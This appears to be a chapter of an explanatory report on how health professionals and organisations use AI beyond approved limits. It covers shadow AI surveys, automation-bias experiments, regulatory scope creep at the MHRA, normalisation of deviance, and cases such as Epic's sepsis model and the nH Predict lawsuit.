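Simulated consultations are a little closer to practice. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared eight doctors with a medical AI system called Doctorina and four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, in 150 invented consultations in Polish. The researchers recommend testing Doctorina next in several working clinics and measuring outcomes that matter to patients. This is sensible advice, because simulated patients poorly predicted real people's difficulties in the Oxford study.

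A clinic cannot run a new randomised trial each time a developer updates a model, but it can keep a set of difficult cases from its own practice and test the old and new versions on them. The clinic enters each case in the format its staff use, and clinicians compare the answers without knowing which version produced them. If the new version does at least as well on the dangerous cases, the earlier trial remains useful evidence, and the clinic can introduce the update under closer supervision.

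## Why do professionals use AI beyond the limits?

Professionals exceed limits on AI mainly by using tools their organisation has not approved, or by using approved tools without doing the required checks. For example, one doctor might draft a referral in a personal ChatGPT account but correct every line, while another might sign notes from the hospital's AI scribe without reading them. Most research on why professionals do this comes from health care. Lawyers have mostly explained their reasons to judges, after something went wrong.

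### Tools that nobody approved

Shadow AI means AI tools that staff use at work without their organisation's approval. In December 2025 a research firm surveyed 518 American health workers, half of them administrators, about shadow AI. According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, 17% had used an unapproved tool. The share was 15% among doctors and 19% among administrators. About one in ten respondents had used one for direct patient care.

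Half of the respondents said they needed to work faster. Clinicians mentioned curiosity slightly more often than better functions, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026), which commissioned the survey. A faster approved tool would meet the need for speed, but it might not stop people from trying new tools. Some may also not have known they were breaking a rule. Only 29% of clinicians and 17% of administrators said they were aware of their organisation's main AI policies, and only 9% of clinicians had actively helped develop them.

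Wolters Kluwer sells AI tools to hospitals, and the survey's report advises hospitals to find approved tools that meet their staff's needs. The company therefore benefits if shadow AI looks common. But people tend to under-report their own rule-breaking, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 17%.

Many general practitioners (GPs) in the UK have had no rule against using AI. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,005 GPs in January 2025 for *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. A quarter had used generative AI in their clinical work, up from a fifth a year earlier. Of those users, 71% had used ChatGPT, 27% had asked for possible diagnoses and 24% had asked for treatment options. Only 3% of all the GPs surveyed said their employer had prohibited such tools, and 95% had received no training in them from their employer.

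GPs whose employer had banned AI were more likely to use it than those whose employer had not, but this doesn't show that bans increase AI use. Only 35 GPs reported a ban, and a practice may have introduced one because its doctors were already using AI. Doctors who use AI are also more likely to find out whether their employer allows it.

Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* describes a larger survey, of 2,108 GPs. Thirteen per cent used only AI tools that their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. So more than half of the GPs who used AI used at least one tool they had found themselves. GPs under 35 were the most likely to use only tools they had found themselves, at 15%.

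These GPs had little help choosing AI tools. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) blames a lack of consistent national guidance and describes the result as a "wild west". Healthcare Management's *Over quarter of GPs use AI* reports that GPs often choose tools based on colleagues' experience or AI companies' marketing. Neither colleagues' experience nor marketing is a good guide to how often a tool makes dangerous mistakes.

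Most GPs who use their own AI tools know there are risks. In the Nuffield Trust's survey, 70% of them worried about clinical errors and 80% about legal liability. The figures were not much higher among GPs who did not use AI, at 83% and 89%. So warning doctors that AI makes mistakes would tell most of them something they already believe.

### Drafts that nobody checks

Checking is harder to study than the choice of tool, because people may not remember how carefully they read. Between January and March 2026, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, asked staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, about their checking. Of the 126 doctors, nurses and public health specialists studied, 56 used generative AI at least weekly for clinical documents. They mainly used it to write referral letters, discharge letters and discharge summaries, and 89% used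 ChatGPT.

These regular users said they checked an average of only 70% of outputs line by line before putting them into the record, even though 64% of the users had come across at least one clinically relevant error. The questionnaire defined this as an error that could have affected a patient's care if nobody had corrected it. Examples included a wrong dose, an invented finding and a missing diagnosis.

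Users who trusted the tools more tended to check their outputs less. The correlation was −0.31, with a plausible range from −0.53 to −0.06, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Users who had met a serious error checked 74% of outputs, while those who had not checked 64%. Trust may make people check less, but checking less may also preserve trust, because people who rarely check find few errors. Similarly, an error may have led some users to check more, while others may have found errors because they already checked more.

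The survey covered one hospital and included only 40% of the staff invited. The checking figures come from 56 people's estimates of their own behaviour, which may overstate how careful they were. The researchers did not compare any documents with patients' records, so they could not say whether errors got through. The share of faulty drafts that users checked could also have been higher or lower than 70%, depending on which drafts they skipped.

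The Romanian survey does not clearly fit either of the two kinds of behaviour. The users mostly relied on consumer chatbots, and only about one in five knew of any hospital guidance on generative AI. Many had not been told which tool to use or how much to check. The figures are therefore better evidence of how people check without instructions than of how often they disobey clear ones.

### Why people stop checking

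Checking AI output takes time now, while the errors it prevents are rare, show up later and often harm someone else. Suppose that one AI draft in 200 contains a serious mistake and that a proper check takes three minutes. Checking 100 drafts then takes a doctor five hours, and there is a 61% chance that none of them contains a serious mistake. A doctor who skips the checks saves those five hours and may never hear of a mistake in a letter they signed, because it may surface months later in another clinic. Both doctors therefore conclude from experience that checking is a waste of time, although it could prevent up to 50 serious mistakes across 10,000 drafts.

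People also pay less attention when a machine seems to have done the work. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites research by Skitka and colleagues prompted by aviation accidents. They argued that people given automated cues put less effort into looking for other information and using all the information they have. The article also describes a study of heart tracings in which software far less fluent than a language model wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

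Working conditions can make this worse. The registration of a 2025 trial on automation bias, reproduced by MedPath, lists crowded clinics, fatigue and financial incentives that favour speed over thoroughness. Veeva's version, *Automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning*, also lists diffusion of responsibility, where each person assumes that someone or something else has checked. The researchers offered these as likely causes and did not test them separately. Managers control several of them, so their decisions about staffing or targets may lead to an individual's lapse.

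A later trial suggests that doctors can catch more errors if they know where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a coloured signal showing how far to trust the advice in each case. The signal was based on ratings from three other AI models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). This fits the idea that limited attention was part of the problem. But the signal also gave the doctors new information, so some may have followed it without working out what was wrong.

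### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by giving professionals wrong advice and seeing who follows it. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, explains that the first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and that 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

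Knowledge of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. One group received unaltered recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group given the errors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment (plausible range 8 to 20).

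KAUST's announcement of a talk on this research, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), compares the second group with "unassisted physicians", but the trial had no such group. The trial shows how much harm the errors did, but not whether the doctors would have done better without AI. It also had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested a language model that cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. After answering each question, they saw the model's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Of 736 answers, the doctors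 changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

In 48 decisions, the doctor started with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. The doctors gave up the right answer in about a third of these. The sources made a large difference. Doctors who thought no source supported the model's wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions, while those who thought at least one source supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23.

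These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the sources at random. The result is still worrying because these doctors looked at the evidence, and a passage on the right disease apparently convinced them even though it did not establish the answer. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a summary of a review of 45 studies, describes a similar problem with AI explanations, which can increase trust but can also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much.

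*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate of automation bias. The researchers asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or 7%, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to a wrong answer. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone followed it to a right answer.

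The AI caused more harmful reversals than helpful ones at the threshold, even though it made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. The experts never repeated the task without AI, so some of the 38 might have changed their minds anyway. A ten-second countdown did not make wrong reversals more frequent, but it raised the experts' average error in those cases from 19 to 28 percentage points.

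### Why the results differ so much

The four experiments produced results from 7% to 60 points partly because they measured different things:

| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | Own answer first? | Main result | Cases it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 12 of the last 40 suggestions | No | Accuracy 37 to 60 points lower | Only cases with wrong advice |
| AI-trained doctors | 3 of 6 cases | Not required | Scores 14 points lower | All cases, including those with correct advice |
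| Dermatology | About 1 question in 7 | Yes, just before | About a third gave way | Only cases where the doctor was right and the AI wrong |
| Pathology | Large errors on about half of the images | Yes, at least two weeks before | 7% wrongly overturned | All assessments |

A result can change more than tenfold depending only on which decisions are counted. In the dermatology study, the same doctors went from right to wrong in 3% of all decisions, in about 35% of those where they were initially right and the model was wrong, and in 65% of those where a source also seemed to support the wrong model. The 7% from the pathology study is comparable with the 3%, not the 35%.

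By a similar rough calculation, if the errors lowered the AI-trained doctors' scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points instead of 14. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the loss among those who saw wrong advice was about 40 points, close to the figure for very experienced radiologists.

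The design of each experiment also matters. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, which gave them reason to relax. They also saw each suggestion before committing to an answer. The dermatology doctors had just chosen their own answer, so they would notice any disagreement and had a choice to defend. Real use is often closer to the radiologists' experiment, since a tool may be right for weeks before it fails and often gives its answer before the professional has chosen one.

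Experience protected the radiologists to some extent, and the more experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI. But the Vanderbilt summary describes the evidence on experience as inconsistent. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software slightly helped the weakest readers find cancers but made the six best readers miss more. A hospital therefore can't assume that its senior staff are safe from automation bias.

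People defer to advice in general, not only to advice from AI. Roy and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who gave clinicians wrong advice and said it came from either an AI or a human expert. The clinicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. But an AI system can give far more advice than a colleague could, and may never indicate that its advice is uncertain.

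A hospital can't work out from these percentages alone how many patients would be worse off, because that also depends on how often its own system is wrong. Suppose that doctors alone would be right in 80% of the cases where the AI is wrong, but follow the AI in 35% of those. If the AI is wrong in 14% of all cases, about 39 patients in 1,000 get a worse decision because of it. If it is wrong in 2%, between five and six do. Better models can thus reduce the harm even if doctors are just as likely to follow wrong advice, unless the doctors respond by checking less.

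There is less evidence from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who did not. The diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not detectably differ, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot. This is reassuring about that system, but the researchers did not plant errors in its advice, and doctors could still have followed a bad suggestion in a few cases without noticeably changing the average.

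### Is it reasonable to go past the limits?

Some professionals have good reasons for using unapproved tools. If their employer provides no AI tools, the alternative to ChatGPT may be a late letter or another evening of unpaid work. According to the Nuffield Trust, GPs in deprived areas are less likely to have AI tools from their practice. Its focus groups also suggested that some of England's regional health boards forbid all AI while others encourage doctors to test it. A careful GP could therefore break a rule in one region by doing something that is allowed in another. One reader of Pulse commented that most doctors are better than most civil servants or managers at deciding what is safe to use with patients.

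Even deferring to an AI can be sensible. In the dermatology study, the doctor was wrong and the model right in 171 decisions, while the reverse was true in only 48. A doctor who knew only that the model disagreed would have done better to switch. The doctors kept their own wrong answer in 61 of the 171 decisions, so they lost more correct answers by relying on the model too little than by relying on it too much.

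*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, published in 2024, that supports the same conclusion. In it, 50 American doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Many of the doctors who had the model must have missed or rejected good advice. Simply telling doctors to trust AI less could make this problem worse.

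The benefits of a good tool can also be large. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 lung cases with and without a purpose-built AI system. The system raised their accuracy from 83% to 92% and cut the median time per case by 18%. Staff have reason to be impatient when a hospital takes years to approve such a system, but that doesn't justify using whatever else is available. The researchers had validated their system on lung tissue, and nobody has done the same for a consumer chatbot that a pathologist opens on a phone.

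Individual professionals are also badly placed to judge the risks. They notice the time they save but can't see how often the tool is wrong across thousands of patients, or what happens to the text they paste into it. Another Pulse reader wrote that "sometimes we don't know what we don't know", and asked where companies would analyse the data and whether patients had agreed. In the Romanian survey, 30% of regular users worried about confidentiality, compared with 66% of other respondents. Stoiacovici and colleagues found no evidence that either group's view was more accurate, and did not ask whether users had entered details that could identify patients.

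Even the time saved is uncertain. The Romanian users thought that AI saved them 26 minutes a day, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, users did not report a clearly lower burden of paperwork than other staff. GPs in the Nuffield Trust's focus groups did report saving time, which they mostly used to rest and to work less overtime. That rest is a legitimate benefit and may well make doctors safer, but their use of AI also exposes patients to a risk, usually without the patients knowing it.

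Professionals might use an unapproved tool because the approved one is slow or missing, but that does not excuse skipping the check. An unapproved tool needs more checking than an approved one, because nobody in the organisation has tested it. Checking only the drafts that look doubtful could be a reasonable compromise if professionals could tell which drafts were wrong. The dermatology study suggests that they can when the evidence looks weak, but often can't when a wrong answer looks well supported.

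How good the excuse is therefore depends on what the AI is used for. Suppose a GP's practice has neither approved an AI tool nor banned their use. If she has a chatbot tidy the wording of a referral letter, leaves out anything that could identify the patient, and checks the result against the record, the risk is small and the patient may get the letter sooner. But if she asks it for a diagnosis and accepts the answer because the references look right, she could be misled in the same way as the dermatology doctors.

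## Why do organisations widen the use of a system?

A GP who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis knows that she is trying something new, but an organisation can widen its use of a system so gradually that no step seems new. A hospital might buy an AI scribe to transcribe appointments, have it draft letters the next year and suggest diagnoses the year after, and approve each new use because it differs little from the last.

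This kind of scope creep is close to what legal scholars call function creep. In an abstract that The Living Library reprints, Bert-Jaap Koops defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system properly does. The system ends up being used for something different, and people have grounds to object because the change was too gradual for anyone to discuss it.

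### Small steps that add up

Suppose a hospital committee accepts any update that raises the rate of harmful errors by no more than a fifth over the version in use. The committee would approve five updates in a row that each raised the rate by a fifth, and together they would multiply the original rate by about 2.5. If it compared each update with the original version instead, it would reject the second.

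The MHRA's February 2026 workshop examined two British products that could change in this way. The first, TORTUS, is an AI scribe that writes notes and letters for a clinician to approve. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), where companies describe their own products, its maker says that scribes might also come to produce diagnostic codes, recommendations from clinical guidelines, summaries of patients' records and orders for tests. Each of these functions would save time for a doctor who already has the scribe open.

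A scribe's legal status can depend on a small difference in one of these functions. Under the MHRA's July 2026 guidance, a scribe is still not a medical device if it suggests the standard code for asthma when someone has named asthma in the appointment. It is a medical device if it works out from the conversation that the patient may have asthma and suggests that diagnosis, although the two suggestions could look the same on screen.

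Makers of most devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, certify their own products, but an outside body must certify those in Class IIa. A scribe falls into Class IIa if, for example, its maker intends doctors to rely on its estimate of how likely a disease is. TORTUS was in Class I at the time of the workshop. The company now describes it as the first scribe certified in Class IIa, so the company has accepted more outside scrutiny as its product develops.

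TORTUS's maker also warns that a scribe can go beyond its purpose without anyone adding a function. In the company's tests on real consultations, an AI judge found that 39% of notes contained at least one statement that had no basis in the conversation and could affect a clinical decision. That was with the product's two safety systems off; with them on, the figure was 20%. Such statements are better understood as errors than as a new use, and the MHRA says that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose. But a doctor who acts on one of these statements is still getting decision support that nobody approved.

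The second product, Nu, is an AI health coach in the app of Numan, a company that provides weight-loss treatment online. Nu gives general advice on food, exercise and habits, and Numan considers it a wellbeing product. The company brought a series of possible additions to the workshop, starting with explanations of patients' own blood results. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Cohort* points out that many patients already look for such explanations online, where the quality varies, which is a good reason to add them to Nu.

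According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), workshop participants were comfortable with Numan's product, Nu, giving general advice, but saw it differently once it interpreted an individual's results. Telling a user that her haemoglobin is low is less clearly a diagnosis than telling her that she seems to have iron deficiency anaemia, though either might change what she does. Participants did not agree on an exact threshold, but they thought Nu would approach the legal boundary if it used a person's medical data to diagnose, manage or treat a condition, or if Numan claimed that it did.

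When a system remembers past conversations, it is harder to tell where medical monitoring begins. Numan added a chat history because patients wanted to return to earlier conversations, for instance to find a recipe while shopping. That is clearly not medical monitoring, but a later version might use months of symptoms and blood results to personalise its advice. The MHRA notes that software for personalising advice can have the same design as software for monitoring a patient, and concludes that low-risk features can together make a different product.

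### What makes AI easy to widen

Organisations can widen the use of a general-purpose model without buying anything new. A law firm that licensed one to summarise documents can immediately use it to predict the outcome of a case, with no new contract to prompt a review. By contrast, a hospital that has a fracture detector and also wants to detect tumours has to buy another product, so somebody must ask for the money and explain why.

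In *Function creep*, Kornweitz argues that creep is the normal way algorithmic systems operate, because their makers build them to serve many functions. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen discuss the different view that surveillance technology spreads because its users are creative. The two views fit together fairly well. A broad licence makes a new use cheap, but someone still has to think of that use, and someone else has to allow it or fail to notice it.

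Sometimes a system gains abilities that the organisation using it did not request. Makers of AI scribes can add complex functions quickly because the underlying models are so flexible. Companies also told the MHRA that when their product runs on another firm's model, its behaviour can change in ways that are hard to trace to a particular update. A few months after approving a product, a hospital may be using a rather different one.

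Sellers can suggest wider uses through a name or slogan. Participants at the MHRA workshop gave the example of calling a non-clinical tool a "Clinical Companion". They also worried that companies might present Class I registration as a mark of quality, although it mostly records the maker's own declaration. A maker's claims can even decide whether a product is legally a medical device. In the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only summarises is not a device, but an identical one is if its maker says it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

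The Royal College of Physicians objected that similar tools could face different rules because of their marketing. This is a fair criticism, because a summary can influence a diagnosis whatever its maker claims. The rule at least gives makers a reason not to oversell. The MHRA looks at websites and sales presentations as well as the instructions, so a disclaimer in one place does not cancel a medical claim in another.

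An organisation can also widen a system's authority without changing the software, by cutting the staff who review its output. In the MHRA's programme, DeepX Health, which makes AI that assesses skin lesions, explored whether it could plan staged reductions in how often clinicians confirm the results. The programme also covered Safe Summarisation, NHS England's tool for summarising hospital stays, where the concern was that staff would gradually read the summaries less carefully without anyone deciding that they should.

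A system's good record encourages organisations to use it more widely and supervise it less. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who warns that organisations relax or drop human oversight of AI "because 'it worked last time.'"

### Normalisation of deviance

The title of Rehberger's essay comes from "normalisation of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process by which breaking a safety rule comes to seem normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. She developed it by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers from the company that made the boosters argued that the seals might fail in the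 cold. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch believed it was safe.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the companies building advanced AI are open to the same process. They take four mechanisms from earlier research and illustrate them with Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019:

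- **Production pressure** makes safety checks look like delay. NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times, and engineers who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.
- **False assurance from past success** treats the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety, as NASA did with the O-rings.
- **Structural secrecy** means that the division of labour keeps information from the people who need it. Operators at Three Mile Island had long dealt with small faults through informal workarounds, often without reporting them. When a valve stuck open, they misunderstood what was happening inside the reactor.
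- **Weakened independent oversight** occurs when a regulator grows too close to the industry it supervises. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety work on the 737 MAX that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

The 737 MAX is also the closest parallel to scope creep. Its MCAS software, which could push the aircraft's nose down, began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then gave it more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In both crashes, MCAS pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data, and the pilots could not override it in time.

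Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their argument rests on analogy. Their observations of AI companies are consistent with normalisation, but also with organisations learning under difficult conditions. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so all three ended in disaster. They include no organisations that drifted in the same way without harm, so the cases show how drift can lead to an accident but not how often it does.

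### Do the mechanisms apply to hospitals, law firms and universities?

Barkett and colleagues cite some evidence of normalisation of deviance in health care, from a review of 33 studies that found it in all five industries covered. The review did not cover law or education, so the case for law firms and universities depends on how closely their circumstances match those of the industries studied.

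Production pressure is easy to recognise in a hospital with a waiting list or a university with 600 scripts to mark before the exam board meets. In a law firm, the pressure depends partly on how clients pay, because a firm gains more from the time AI saves when it charges a fixed fee than when it bills by the hour.

False assurance is probably an even greater problem here than it was at NASA. The loss of the shuttle was public, but the people who approved an AI system may never learn of a missed allergy or an unfair mark. Because the harm falls on one person at a time, there may also be no inquiry to stop the drift.

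All three organisations are prone to structural secrecy. The people who buy an AI system are often not the ones who use it, and complaints may go to a third office. A tutor who notices that an AI marks second-language students too harshly might tell a colleague but not the department that holds the licence. The loss of caveats that Hill describes also keeps the people who approve a system from learning about its problems.

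Oversight differs more. Opposing lawyers are paid to find mistakes in court filings, and a friendly relationship with a regulator is unlikely to weaken that check. Private advice and contracts get no such check until a dispute arises. Universities often have external examiners, who usually see only a sample of the work.

English hospitals now have to do more of the checking themselves because many AI scribes fall outside medical device law. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the July guidance dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who said it relies on doctors to judge products they have no training to assess. The chief executive of TORTUS wrote that the MHRA had passed the job of assurance to NHS buyers, and recommended Class IIa as the clearest standard for choosing a product. His company benefits if hospitals agree, but his point about the buyers is fair, because a hospital that hopes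 to save money with a scribe is not an independent judge of its safety.

Deviance also requires a rule to deviate from. Barkett and colleagues note that when a technology is new, common practice becomes the standard. If a clinic has never said how carefully its staff should check AI letters, skipping the check can be normal from the first day, without any drift from a stricter practice.

### Drift or deliberate cost-cutting?

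A simpler rival explanation is that managers know a wider use or a smaller review team will harm some people, and go ahead because it saves money. Researchers call this the "amoral calculator" model. Barkett and colleagues, following Vaughan, think it wrongly blames organisational failures on bad people, but their evidence does not rule it out. Boeing modified the old 737 because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and because it spared airlines the cost of simulator training. Those were conscious commercial choices, even if nobody at Boeing expected them to cause a crash.

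An organisation can make the same cut by knowingly trading risk for savings or by drifting. In an invented example, a hospital produces 100,000 AI notes a year, one in 2,000 contains a serious mistake, and a three-minute review of each note catches 80% of these mistakes. The review prevents 40 serious mistakes a year and takes 5,000 hours. At £40 an hour, it costs £200,000, or £5,000 for each mistake prevented. A manager who works this out and cancels the review is trading risk for savings. Another who cancels it because the last 500 notes caused no trouble is drifting, since there is a 78% chance that 500 notes contain no serious mistake even before anyone reviews them.

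Barkett and colleagues propose a test based on how an organisation revises its safety rules. If it is learning, the revisions should follow new safety information, but if it is drifting, they should follow competitive events such as a rival's launch. This could separate learning from drift, but it would not identify deliberate cost-cutting, which would also follow competition. For that, an investigator needs to find out what the managers knew:

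| Evidence | Drift | Deliberate trade | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What came before the change | A deadline, or a long period without visible trouble | A savings target or a competitor's move | New test results or monitoring data |
| What managers had on file about the risk | Little beyond past success | An estimate of harm or legal exposure, set against the savings | Results for the new use, including its limits |
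| How they respond to proof of serious errors | With surprise; they may restore the check or call the case a one-off | They change course only if the costs change | They investigate, and narrow the use if necessary |

The middle row is the most informative but also the easiest to manipulate, because a manager who suspects bad news can avoid commissioning the estimate. A missing estimate therefore suggests drift only if nobody blocked or ignored a request for one. Outsiders rarely see such records unless a court orders their release, which is one reason to follow the litigation over insurers' algorithms. The two explanations can also apply to different parties at once, as when a seller knowingly exaggerates what its product can do and a hospital gradually comes to believe it.

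The remedy depends on which explanation is right. Showing managers the true error rate could stop drift, but it would do little to change the mind of a manager who already knew the rate and accepted it. Fines or liability might change that manager's mind.

### When widening is learning from experience

Organisations often widen the use of a system because they have found that it works. A limit set before anyone had used the system was partly a guess, and keeping it forever would waste what staff have learned since. The MHRA makes a similar argument about updates, warning that AI products may become less safe and effective if their makers cannot update them efficiently. Panakeia, a company whose software analyses tissue from colorectal cancers, told the regulator that a new version performed better with no change in its purpose or level of risk. A hospital that refused such an update for fear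 of scope creep would give its patients a worse test.

Reducing human review can be reasonable too. Clinicians advising the MHRA's programme acknowledged that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own transcription. If an AI scribe does better than that and its remaining errors are minor, a hospital might help more patients by moving some of the reviewers' time to other work. The 5,000 hours in the example above would be enough for many appointments.

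Whether experience with a system justifies wider use depends on how similar the new task is to the old one. A hospital that has carefully checked 20,000 of a system's routine letters and found very few faults could reasonably check fewer of them, or try the system on similar letters in another department. But the hospital has learned almost nothing about whether the system can choose a drug, which it has never had to do.

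## What has happened when health care went past the limits?

In well-documented health care cases, people have used AI in settings where nobody had tested it, given its output too much authority, used it for tasks it was not meant for, or used it without a professional. The evidence ranges from measurements on tens of thousands of patients to claims not yet tested in court.

### Setting: the Epic sepsis model

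Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

The limit in this case was on where the model could be used. Epic's accuracy figures came from the hospitals where it had tested the model, and the company said other hospitals needed to tune the model before relying on it. Many hospitals adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

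In 2021 a University of Michigan team published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays. The team measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic, the model's developer, had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

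Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model. The right threshold does vary between hospitals, but changing it either reduces missed cases and adds false alarms or does the reverse. It cannot improve the 0.63, which takes every possible threshold into account. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. So the model did as well as Epic had reported in some places and was useless in others. One likely reason is that it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the alert may come too late to help.

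Nobody has established how many patients the model harmed. Doctors were also looking for sepsis, so some of the patients it missed were still treated. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis (7% of all those with sepsis) who had not received antibiotics in time, so it could have helped a few people. The 2021 test is strong evidence that the model worked much worse than its developer had reported, but it did not measure whether patients were better or worse off.

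In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had all adjusted it this way. The table shows the results when each system set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Accuracy measure (0.5 is chance) | Threshold score | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
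|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 and did worse than the second at every site. But the setting still matters, because Michigan would miss many more cases if it copied Emory's threshold of 37. The second version also gives no reliable score in the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that gap, and the researchers had to leave them out of the accuracy figures.

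Most alerts are still false alarms, and the improved results may slightly overstate the new model's accuracy. Staff who see an alert may order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, so this effect was probably small. They did not test whether the new model saves lives.

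Hospitals were slow to replace the old version. Michigan, where the 2021 test took place, used it for alerts before switching in late 2024. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Authority: the nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Some of their members need rehabilitation in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. NaviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, handles many of these cases. Its program, nH Predict, estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing the patient with similar past patients.

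The limit was on how far that estimate could decide a patient's care. UnitedHealthcare's insurance agreements stated that its clinical staff and physicians "make decisions on the health care services you receive". The patients and families suing the company allege that nH Predict made those decisions instead. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), they claim the company required employees to follow the program's "rigid criteria" or risk losing their jobs, whatever the patient's own doctor recommended.

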